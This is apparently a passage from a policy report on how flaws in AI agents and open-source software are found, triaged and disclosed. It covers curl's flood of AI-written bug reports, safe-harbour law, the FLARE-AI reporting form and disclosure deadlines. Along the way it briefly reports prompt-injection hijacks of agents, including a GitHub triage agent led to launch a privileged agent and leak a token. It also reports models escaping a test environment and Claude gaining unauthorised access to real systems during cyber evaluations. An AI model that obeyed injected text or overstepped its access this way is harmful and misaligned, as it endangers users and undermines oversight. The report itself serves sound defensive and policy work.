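The most important difference is probably what each group tests. A laboratory that tests only the model can miss how the rest of the product affects safety. Extra safeguards can make a product safer than the model inside it, as the classifiers did in four of veganmosfet's trials. The code around the model can also make the product less safe, as it did in Claude for Chrome.

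The clearest advantage of laboratories is repeatability. An outside finder can show that a product has a flaw but usually can't tell whether the next version is better. A laboratory can tell by running the same tests on both versions, as long as the models still fail some of them.

Incentives can distort the results of both laboratory testing and outside discovery. A company chooses which of its tests to publish, and a security firm gains attention from alarming findings. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the problem by reporting results on Gray Swan's benchmark as well as their own tests, though Gray Swan also works for both companies.

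Most of these differences have exceptions. OpenAI also tests finished products, and academics such as Shaikh and Montaruli have run the same attacks on many models without working for any of the companies that made the models.

### Evaluators with inside access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some independent organisations more access than outsiders normally get. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

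OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These evaluators can examine things hobbyists never see, such as unreleased models and internal records. A hobbyist works with a customer's account and may have to guess how a fix works, as Rehberger did with Google's Bard. The company has also agreed to work with its evaluators, but it can leave a hobbyist's email unanswered for months.

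Hobbyists have more freedom in other ways. They can test any product the law allows, without an invitation or an agreed scope. Guan found the same weakness in tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub because he could try a flaw from one company's product on another's. Hobbyists also don't have to show the company a draft or let it remove anything, unless they have accepted a bounty programme's confidentiality rules.

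Redactions can remove important evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public could not check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

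That assessment covered the pace of research, and evaluators of this kind may spend little time on flaws in particular products. A missing check in a browser extension could easily fall outside their scope, so inside access supplements the work of outside finders but does not replace it.

### Why nobody can say who finds more

The public record is too incomplete to compare how many flaws each side has found. Outside finders usually want credit and publish what they find. Company staff can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and a system card that gives a success rate doesn't list the individual flaws behind it.

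Companies sometimes announce flaws they find themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing had found a new class of prompt injection attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar discoveries it has not disclosed.

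Other flaws found internally become publicly known only when an outsider reports them too. Anthropic told Guan that its own staff had already found the flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, and Google closed one of Rehberger's reports on Jules as already tracked. Outsiders can seldom check such replies, but in Guan's case the corrected code was already public when he reported the flaw.

A company's list of known problems also depends on how thoroughly it has searched its own records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its old cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These cases did not involve prompt injection.

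The outsiders' record is incomplete too, since people rarely publish failed attacks. Some reports stay private because the maker never fixes the flaw or the finder stops pursuing it.

A fair count would require companies to list the flaws they fixed, with the date and the name of whoever found each one first. The overlap between what staff and outsiders found would also help estimate how many flaws remain. If both groups kept finding the same flaws independently, there might be few left, whereas two long lists with few flaws in common would suggest many. The estimate would probably be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first.

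## 2026: AI-written reports overload the people who check them

In 2026 maintainers often received reports of the same flaw from several finders, because many people outside their projects were searching the code with similar AI tools. Anyone could give a language model source code and, with little effort, get back a long, confident description of a vulnerability, but a person still had to spend time triaging each report.

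This overload is best documented in conventional software, but much of it applies to agents too. Most of OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories concerned ordinary code around the model, which AI tools can search like any other code. Reports of prompt injection can take even longer to check, because one crash is often enough to confirm a memory error, while confirming a hijack may take many trials.

### The end of curl's bounty

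curl is an open-source program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles all use it. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost 30 years, has described on his blog how AI changed the reports it receives.

curl's bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne. By the time it ended, finders had reported 87 flaws that the project confirmed and had earned over $100,000. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne manages for open-source software. In the early years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If one report in twenty is valid, maintainers read twenty to find one. At 15% they read six or seven.

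Stenberg blamed made-up reports written by AI, which he called "AI slop". He also thought that human reporters were doing worse work than before, often because AI had misled them, and that many would rather argue about a flaw's severity than help fix it.

curl's bounty rewarded guessing because confirmed flaws had earned about $1,150 on average. Even a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to someone who could produce it for almost nothing. But curl's problem seems to have been unusually bad. According to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed level or fallen slightly over the same year.

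curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving, although some slop had already reached the new inbox. He could not yet tell whether the drop would last or was a result of the move. GitHub's system suited the team badly, partly because it could not publish false reports or label them as slop. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

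### From false reports to real ones

The reports were much better after that. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, almost all showed signs of AI use, and between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities. In one week that month, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to his weekly email of 11 April.

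The team's workload grew even though the reports improved. In 2025, at most five of every 100 reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2026, the team received 200 reports for every 100 the year before, and 15.5% were real, which makes 31 vulnerabilities and 169 other reports. The team therefore had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and more reports to turn down. Many of the rejected reports were still useful, since about 43% of all reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

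For each confirmed vulnerability, the team had to write a fix, work out when the flaw had entered the code, and explain it in an advisory. Before midyear, Stenberg was spending most of his working days on reports and was worried about his colleagues' health. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, nearly all of low or medium severity. Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, found the first high-severity one since 2023 using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws.

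Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, but if so many projects noticed the change, better AI tools probably explain more of it than curl's decision to stop paying.

Professionals with strong AI tools also sent curl many findings that were not vulnerabilities. The table compares them with the reports from the public.

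| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Read for each one confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | Over 15% | Under 7 |
| 2025 | Under 5% | Over 20 |
| March and April 2026 | 15% to 16% | 6 to 7 |
| Scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Week-long review by Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 1 of 22 at first count | 22 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | 9 |

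The Trail of Bits figure, from Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, looks worse than it is because the 22 issues varied in severity and the team had only just received them. The scanner's 45 findings, by contrast, were all labelled as vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Another had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

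Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but Stenberg thought the scanner labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. curl had also recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, which makes the 11% rate hard to compare with earlier ones. By late 2026 the team's main problem was deciding which of many real bugs could hurt anyone, whereas in 2025 it had been reports of flaws that did not exist.

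### Google and other programmes cut back

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web toolkit Angular. It has paid between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026 Google said that many AI-generated reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. It began asking for better proof, such as a reproduction of the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, its testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a ban on AI-generated reports, which goes further than the statement it quotes.

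On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The pause does not affect reports that Google had already received, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Finders can still report supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with the software before users get it. Google also directed them to its other bounty programmes and its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements. Flaws closely tied to Google's AI products go to a separate programme, so people who find a way to hijack one of its agents can still report it.

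Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Poireault describes the programme as suspended until 2027, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that Google has not set a date to resume accepting these reports. It had reported no further news of the pause by 1 December.

Google gave no figures and did not say whether people had used AI to write the reports, although its complaint in March makes that likely. The reports it received may not have been much worse than curl's. Even in curl's good months, about 85% of reports did not describe real vulnerabilities, and Google could fairly have called that a vast majority. Google also promoted AI as a way to find flaws for much of the year, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

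Other programmes cut back too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards and awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking reports. It said the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had shifted, according to Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*. Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, in some cases to a tenth of the old amount, according to SecurityWeek. Even so, it expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

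### Who finds vulnerabilities now

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was much better at finding software flaws than any publicly available model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used the launch to study how such a model changes who finds vulnerabilities.

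Mosk compared 13 companies that had access, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's AWS and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. He counted the vulnerabilities published in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated this equation:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (access) + error

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in one firm's products in one month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. "Access" is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how much more the numbers grew at firms with access than at firms without it. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784, an increase of about 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month.

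Before getting access to the model, the average company published about four vulnerabilities a month that its own security team had found. Afterwards, it published 32 a month. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, even though outsiders did not have the model.

Most of the growth in outside reports came from people who had no credited vulnerabilities in 2024. Flaws found only by these newcomers quadrupled, while flaws with at least one finder credited in 2024 about doubled. Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited that year. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers who had not worked on them. But they reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products, and were just as likely to stay active.

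The study's abstract mentions only the fall among established researchers, so readers could think outsiders were finding fewer flaws in these companies' products. The fall was small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw every two years for a researcher who had worked mainly on those products. It may have started before the launch, since these researchers' reports to the 13 companies were already declining gradually in 2025.

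Anthropic did not choose the companies at random, and Chinese firms publish vulnerabilities under different rules. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison instead, the estimated increase was only about 40%. That estimate also covered a shorter period and was more uncertain. The finding that there was an increase is therefore more reliable than the estimate of its size.

The study cannot show how many vulnerabilities AI found, because a person who finds a flaw with AI normally takes the credit. Mosk's database credits 39,597 people and only 14 AI systems, but Stenberg believes almost everyone who reports to curl now uses AI. Individuals without a known employer found about 53% of all the vulnerabilities published since January 2024, other organisations found 16.5% and the makers' own teams found 4%. The finder of the remaining 27% is unknown.

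The study also provides little evidence about prompt injection, because it counts published vulnerabilities and many hijacks never get a CVE. It provides more about the ordinary code in agents. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those a test can confirm. Missing checks were common in OpenClaw, and one exposed users of Claude for Chrome. Similar tools should therefore find many flaws in agents, but people will still have to judge which ones matter.

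### More amateurs, or fewer?

AI may let more amateurs contribute, or it may crowd them out as bounties close and companies search their own code. So far the evidence is better that more people are contributing. Newcomers' reports to the Glasswing companies grew fastest, and curl received more reports of real vulnerabilities after it stopped paying for them. In June it fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes to a community effort after Mythos had found just one.

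Not all newcomers are amateurs. Someone without a credit from 2024 could be an experienced programmer, a security company employee, or a researcher who started in 2025. Stenberg writes that most people who report a flaw to curl have never contacted the project before and that many use pseudonyms, so he knows little about them.

The evidence of crowding out is mainly financial. People who searched open-source code for a living lost several sources of income in 2026, and hobbyists lost the chance of a reward. Some experienced researchers seem to have moved away from companies that had Mythos, but they kept finding flaws elsewhere. Hobbyists who look for flaws out of curiosity, or because they use the product, have less reason to stop.

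Crowding out could get worse as companies fix the easier flaws. Stenberg found that bugs in curl were harder for each new AI tool to find after earlier tools had searched it, although 81 vulnerabilities in less than a year suggest that plenty were left. Agent makers such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have Mythos, so outsiders may find fewer mistakes in these companies' ordinary code. Outsiders probably have a more lasting advantage in finding flaws that depend on how people combine and configure agents.

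### What the remedies achieved

Requiring proof helps to exclude invented flaws, but proof that a bug is real does not show that it matters. The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with reproducers (scripts that trigger the reported behaviour), but only five were vulnerabilities. Google closed part of its programme about six months after asking for better proof, so the requirement evidently did not reduce the load enough. Stenberg also asks finders to begin a report with a short explanation in their own words, because people who cannot write one probably do not understand the flaw.

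**Reputation limits.** HackerOne gave finders a reputation score, but Stenberg said that this and its other settings had not kept bad reports out. curl also banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent slop, but still had to end its bounty. In July GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes usually admit people by invitation, which saves reviewers time but makes it harder for newcomers to have their reports considered. This is a serious drawback if newcomers are finding a growing share of the flaws.

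**Deposits.** Several people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. In theory, even a small deposit that finders lose when a report is false could discourage weak reports. At curl's old rewards, a $12 deposit would have cancelled the expected profit from a report with a 1% chance of being right, while a finder with a 50% chance could still have expected to make more than $500. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. A fee would make even less sense now that curl pays no rewards to offset it.

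**Automated triage.** In May, someone writing to an open-source security mailing list from an AI company's sales address said that filtering reports with AI agents was trivial and very effective, but gave no results. In reply, Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked what would happen if the filter discarded a genuine report, and how a model was supposed to recognise its own errors. If a filter removed 90% of false reports and 10% of real ones, maintainers would have to read only about 45 of the 200 reports in the earlier example, but they would never see three of the 31 vulnerabilities.

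An agent that sorts reports also reads text from strangers, so an attacker can try to hijack it. In August The Hacker News reported such a flaw in the GitHub project for Google's Agent Development Kit, a code library for building agents. Pillar Security had shown that a public issue could make the sorting agent start another agent with more privileges. The researchers were then able to run their own code and take an access token. Google deleted three of the project's AI workflows. The flaw was not in the library that developers download, and there was no sign that attackers had used it.

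curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on other improvements, and no emergency came up. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had. The break did not solve the underlying problem, and curl had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in its October release.

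Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, while still keeping reports of high and critical flaws private. Stenberg hopes volunteers will help assess and fix the publicly reported flaws, though he admits that attackers get slightly more time to use each one. Bachmeyer argued that secrecy protects users less when anyone with the same AI tool could find the same flaw. That argument is weaker for a serious flaw in a widely used agent, where even a short delay may give users time to update.

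## Ways to channel outside discovery responsibly

The remedies that curl, Google and GitHub tried mostly apply after someone submits a report. Other proposals start earlier, because outsiders first need to know whether they are allowed to test the product. Testing an agent means trying to make it misbehave, which many AI companies' terms of service forbid.

### Permission to test

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms deter honest researchers as well as attackers. It reports that some researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its images copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses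 made it hard to open a new account.

The researchers asked AI companies for two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would also waive any terms that forbid the research, and say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sued. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend the researcher's account. If it did, it would offer an appeal and restore the account if the suspension was a mistake.

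In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid other people's data, and if they came across any, they would have to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies. Someone testing an email assistant could meet these conditions by filling test accounts with made-up messages. O'Reilly's fake OpenClaw skill would be harder to defend, because it ran on the computers of people who had not agreed to take part.

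Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise would not protect attackers who claim to be researchers, because it depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Protecting accounts is harder, since a company may have to decide whether to suspend one before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could vouch for people in advance, or that somebody independent could review appeals. Vouching would mostly help academics, so hobbyists without an institution would depend on appeals.

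Companies and finders can also disagree about what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide this themselves, which Longpre and colleagues considered the most important thing to change. Small differences in wording also matter. The US Justice Department's definition requires research to be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and IBM (2025) adds harm to IBM. IBM may only mean damage to its systems, but a company could read such a phrase to include bad publicity. When the two sides disagree, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers them to common practice in security research, which at least gives the finder a basis for their argument.

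Companies have taken up some of these ideas. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case for a safe harbour to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the terms.

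HackerOne's terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limit for agents. If one company's assistant reads mail stored by a second company and posts messages through a third, the finder may need permission from all three. If another company sues the finder over authorised research, the first company can support the finder but can't waive the other company's rights.

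### What US law allows

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is one of two federal laws that cause most of the worry in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Companies can sue under it and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer charge people under this law for good-faith security research.

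That policy covers a different risk from a company's safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue and can't stop a prosecution. Even if the department tells its prosecutors not to bring charges, companies could still sue, and a later administration could change the policy. Finders in other countries also have to check their own law.

The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. In 2024 it refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI, such as whether a model is biased or produces harmful material. NTIA, the government agency that advises on these requests, had supported protection for the research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira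 Perlmutter, said the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their platforms, not from Section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The same decision helped people who test agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office stated that prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how many requests a user can send do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, had asked for this clarification. These methods may still break a company's terms or the computer-misuse law.

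Most existing protections cover security research, so someone who shows that an agent leaks private mail is in a better legal position than someone who studies bias. A finder's protection therefore depends largely on how the company classifies the flaw. OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report about false memories in ChatGPT as a safety issue, and a safe harbour written only for security might not cover someone whose report is classified that way.

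In its current review, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The first comments on new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

### A standard report

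A finder with permission to test still has to work out where to send the result. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, called for standard flaw reports and a shared centre to pass them on. *FLARE-AI*, which several of the same people worked on, is an attempt to build such a system. Its team first examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by companies, government bodies and non-profits.

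The 12 reporting systems had little in common. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, which may deter finders who are unsure of the law. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

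FLARE-AI's form is meant to be short for the finder but still collect what the maker needs. It has six required fields and up to about 30 in all. It starts with three yes-or-no questions that determine which other fields appear. These ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even sending evidence may be illegal.

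Makers also told the team that a report needs more than the model's name. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people can use it on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product, such as Cursor. For an agent, the settings and connected tools also matter. A report of a hijack should also give the number of attempts and successes, since OpenAI requires a 50% success rate and other reviewers may try the attack only a few times.

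The finished report is in a format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen companies, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center. Several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to the form. This is good evidence that the form collects useful information, and the team improved it after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet tested whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

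Making reports easier to send could also make the overload worse. If a made-up flaw takes half an hour to check, a form that sends it to 20 companies wastes ten hours of their time in total. FLARE-AI's designers recognise that people could abuse the system if it lacks proper access controls. A single coordinator could limit this by checking each report before passing it on, but somebody would have to pay the coordinator.

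### Flaws that several makers share

Sending a report to many companies is most useful when they have the same flaw, which is common with agents. Guan's attack worked on three companies' coding tools, and attacks that beat the most resistant model in a public contest often worked on the other models too. If the finder tells only one company, the others may never learn about the flaw. FLARE-AI's survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

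*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could route reports of AI flaws. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. The finder would submit one report without having to guess which companies use the affected model.

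Conventional software already has centres for reporting security flaws. One of them, the CERT Coordination Center, accepts reports about any system and can coordinate a response among several makers. It has begun to handle AI flaws, but it is less well known among AI researchers than among security researchers.

The main objection to sharing a report widely is that it becomes harder to keep secret. If each of 20 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). The first company to fix its product can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can study the fix and try the same attack on other products.

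A centre can reduce this risk by sending everyone a general warning and giving each maker only the details of its own product. The general weakness often can't stay secret, since everyone who builds agents already knows about prompt injection and can read about the image leak. But only a product's maker can fix a gap in its particular safeguards, and other companies rarely need to know about it.

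Coordination also can't force a company to accept responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli knew where to send their five reports about tool poisoning, but the vendors rejected them all. A coordination centre could still help by recording which vendors declined reports and why, so that the next finder could use that record.

### When to publish

When a maker does not answer, the finder has to decide how long to wait. The table compares the main approaches using past cases.

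| Approach | When it works best | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Private report with no deadline | The maker can fix the flaw and is making progress | OpenAI had Preamble's report for four months while developers went on building vulnerable products |
| Private report with a deadline | A fix is possible but the maker may delay | Google had fixed only some of the flaws in Jules when Rehberger published after 84 days |
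| Immediate publication | Attackers already use the flaw, or users can protect themselves and no fix is coming | Strangers took control of a company's Twitter bot within days of Goodside's post |

A deadline gives the maker time and a reason to act, but a 90-day deadline does not suit every product. When an agent runs on the maker's own servers, a fix reaches every user at once, so the finder can publish soon afterwards. When people install the agent themselves, some need extra time to update. A short extension makes sense if the maker has a date for the fix, and an earlier deadline makes sense if attackers have started using the flaw.

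Safe-harbour terms can make it harder for a finder to decide whether to publish when a company doesn't answer. The version that Longpre and colleagues propose protects only finders who follow the company's disclosure rules, including the agreed period of silence. If those rules don't say when the period ends, a finder who publishes after a year without an answer could lose the protection. A fair safe harbour therefore needs a date after which the finder may publish.

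Recent warnings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are relevant to how long finders should wait before publishing a flaw. On 3 November 2026, Martin reported that AI was speeding up both the discovery and the repair of flaws (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software designed for red teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). In December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

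Faster attackers are a reason to withhold working attack text until users have a fix, but also not to stay silent for long, because someone else may find the same flaw. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of discovering it independently. Over three months, the chance is about 27%. If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance would be about 66%, and the finder's silence would protect users much less. Several people did find the Copilot settings flaw independently in 2025.

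The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the November attacks were new. Organisations already had the means to fix them. This supports telling users promptly about every fix, which matters more than the exact length of the deadline. The agency's figures cover cyberattacks in general, so they do not show how quickly attackers start using published flaws in AI agents.

A finder can also publish in stages. Users need to know early which product is affected, what could happen and which setting to change, but they do not need the text of the attack. Rehberger left that text out when he wrote about flaws that OpenAI and Google had not fixed.

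### Public records of flaws

A blog post reaches people who follow the subject, but companies rely on public records to learn whether their software is vulnerable. These records suit some agent flaws better than others.

The fact that a hijack works only some of the time is a weak reason to deny it a CVE. The CVE list has long included race conditions, which attackers can exploit only when two operations happen to overlap, so an attack may fail many times before it succeeds.

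A CVE record can describe the part that the maker fixed, as the record for the 2025 leak in Claude Code does, even though it can't name a version that is immune to prompt injection. For a flaw that depends partly on chance, a useful record would also give the model version, the settings, the date of the test, and the number of attempts and successes. Without the model version, readers could not tell whether a different result in a later test came from a better fix or just a different model. The date helps because makers sometimes change the model without changing the product's version number.

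For open-source agents, GitHub advisories are often quicker than CVEs. *Agents on the Patch Path* found that GitHub reviewed 10,492 advisories published between January and 23 September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw had 629 in the collection, more than any other project. Reviewed advisories feed Dependabot, a GitHub service that warns developers when their projects use a vulnerable package.

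Reviews also became faster. GitHub took an average of about 35 days after first publication to review advisories from July 2022 to August 2025, and about 19 days for a large comparison group from more recent months. One likely reason is that more projects now publish on GitHub first, and GitHub reviews those advisories sooner than ones that first appear in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. But 19 days is still a long time for someone who relies on an automatic alert, and Dependabot can't help with an agent that exists only as a website.

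OWASP's lists describe common kinds of risk. Developers can use them to check a design, and FLARE-AI uses them to classify flaws. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attack techniques and accepts reports of incidents involving any AI system. Neither replaces telling a particular product's users to upgrade. They are more useful for a problem like tool poisoning, which affects many products and may never get a separate CVE for each one.

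### Who pays for triage in volunteer projects

Bounties pay people to find flaws, but in volunteer projects other people have to check the reports without pay. OpenClaw received about 16.6 reports a day in early 2026. At half an hour each, reading them would take more than eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting the time needed for fixes.

Companies that use a project could fund the work, since they benefit from it. Some already employ maintainers, as Red Hat does with OpenClaw. But every company can leave the cost to the others. A company that pays for most of the work may also gain influence over which flaws get attention first, so it would be safer for several companies to pay into a foundation that the maintainers run.

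Companies that search open-source code with their own AI tools have a more direct responsibility. When Anthropic's scanner labelled ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities, curl's maintainers did the sorting. The company running the scanner could pay experienced people to sort the findings before reporting them, or pay the project for its time. Payment should be based on maintainers' hours, not the number of reports, since paying per report would reward a project for receiving more of them.

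Governments could fund the work too, because much public infrastructure runs on the same software. But public grants are slow, and a sudden surge in reports can exhaust a small team in weeks. A coordination centre with paid staff might respond faster by lending reviewers to projects that need them.

AI can do part of the repair work. *Agents on the Patch Path* found direct signs that coding agents, most often Claude, had helped with the fixes for 448 advisories. The study did not measure whether the agents saved maintainers time. A maintainer still has to decide whether a reported flaw matters and whether the proposed fix is safe.

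### What governments require or promise

The strictest new reporting rules are in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. After learning of the attacks, the maker has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how they can protect themselves.

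This duty could prevent some silent fixes, but only when attackers are using the flaw. A demonstration on a researcher's own accounts does not trigger it. Comment and Control might not have triggered it, since Guan named no victims. The Act suits installed agents better than services that run entirely on the web, and it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. From December 2027 it will also require makers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports. That should help finders, since many AI vendors have offered no way to report a flaw.

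FLARE-AI does not produce reports for regulators, so a maker that receives a FLARE-AI report still has to file its own notice under European law. A standard format could save time if regulators agreed to accept it.

Other governments have mostly relied on promises. In November 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories will share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate", which gives them wide discretion. The text has no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign.

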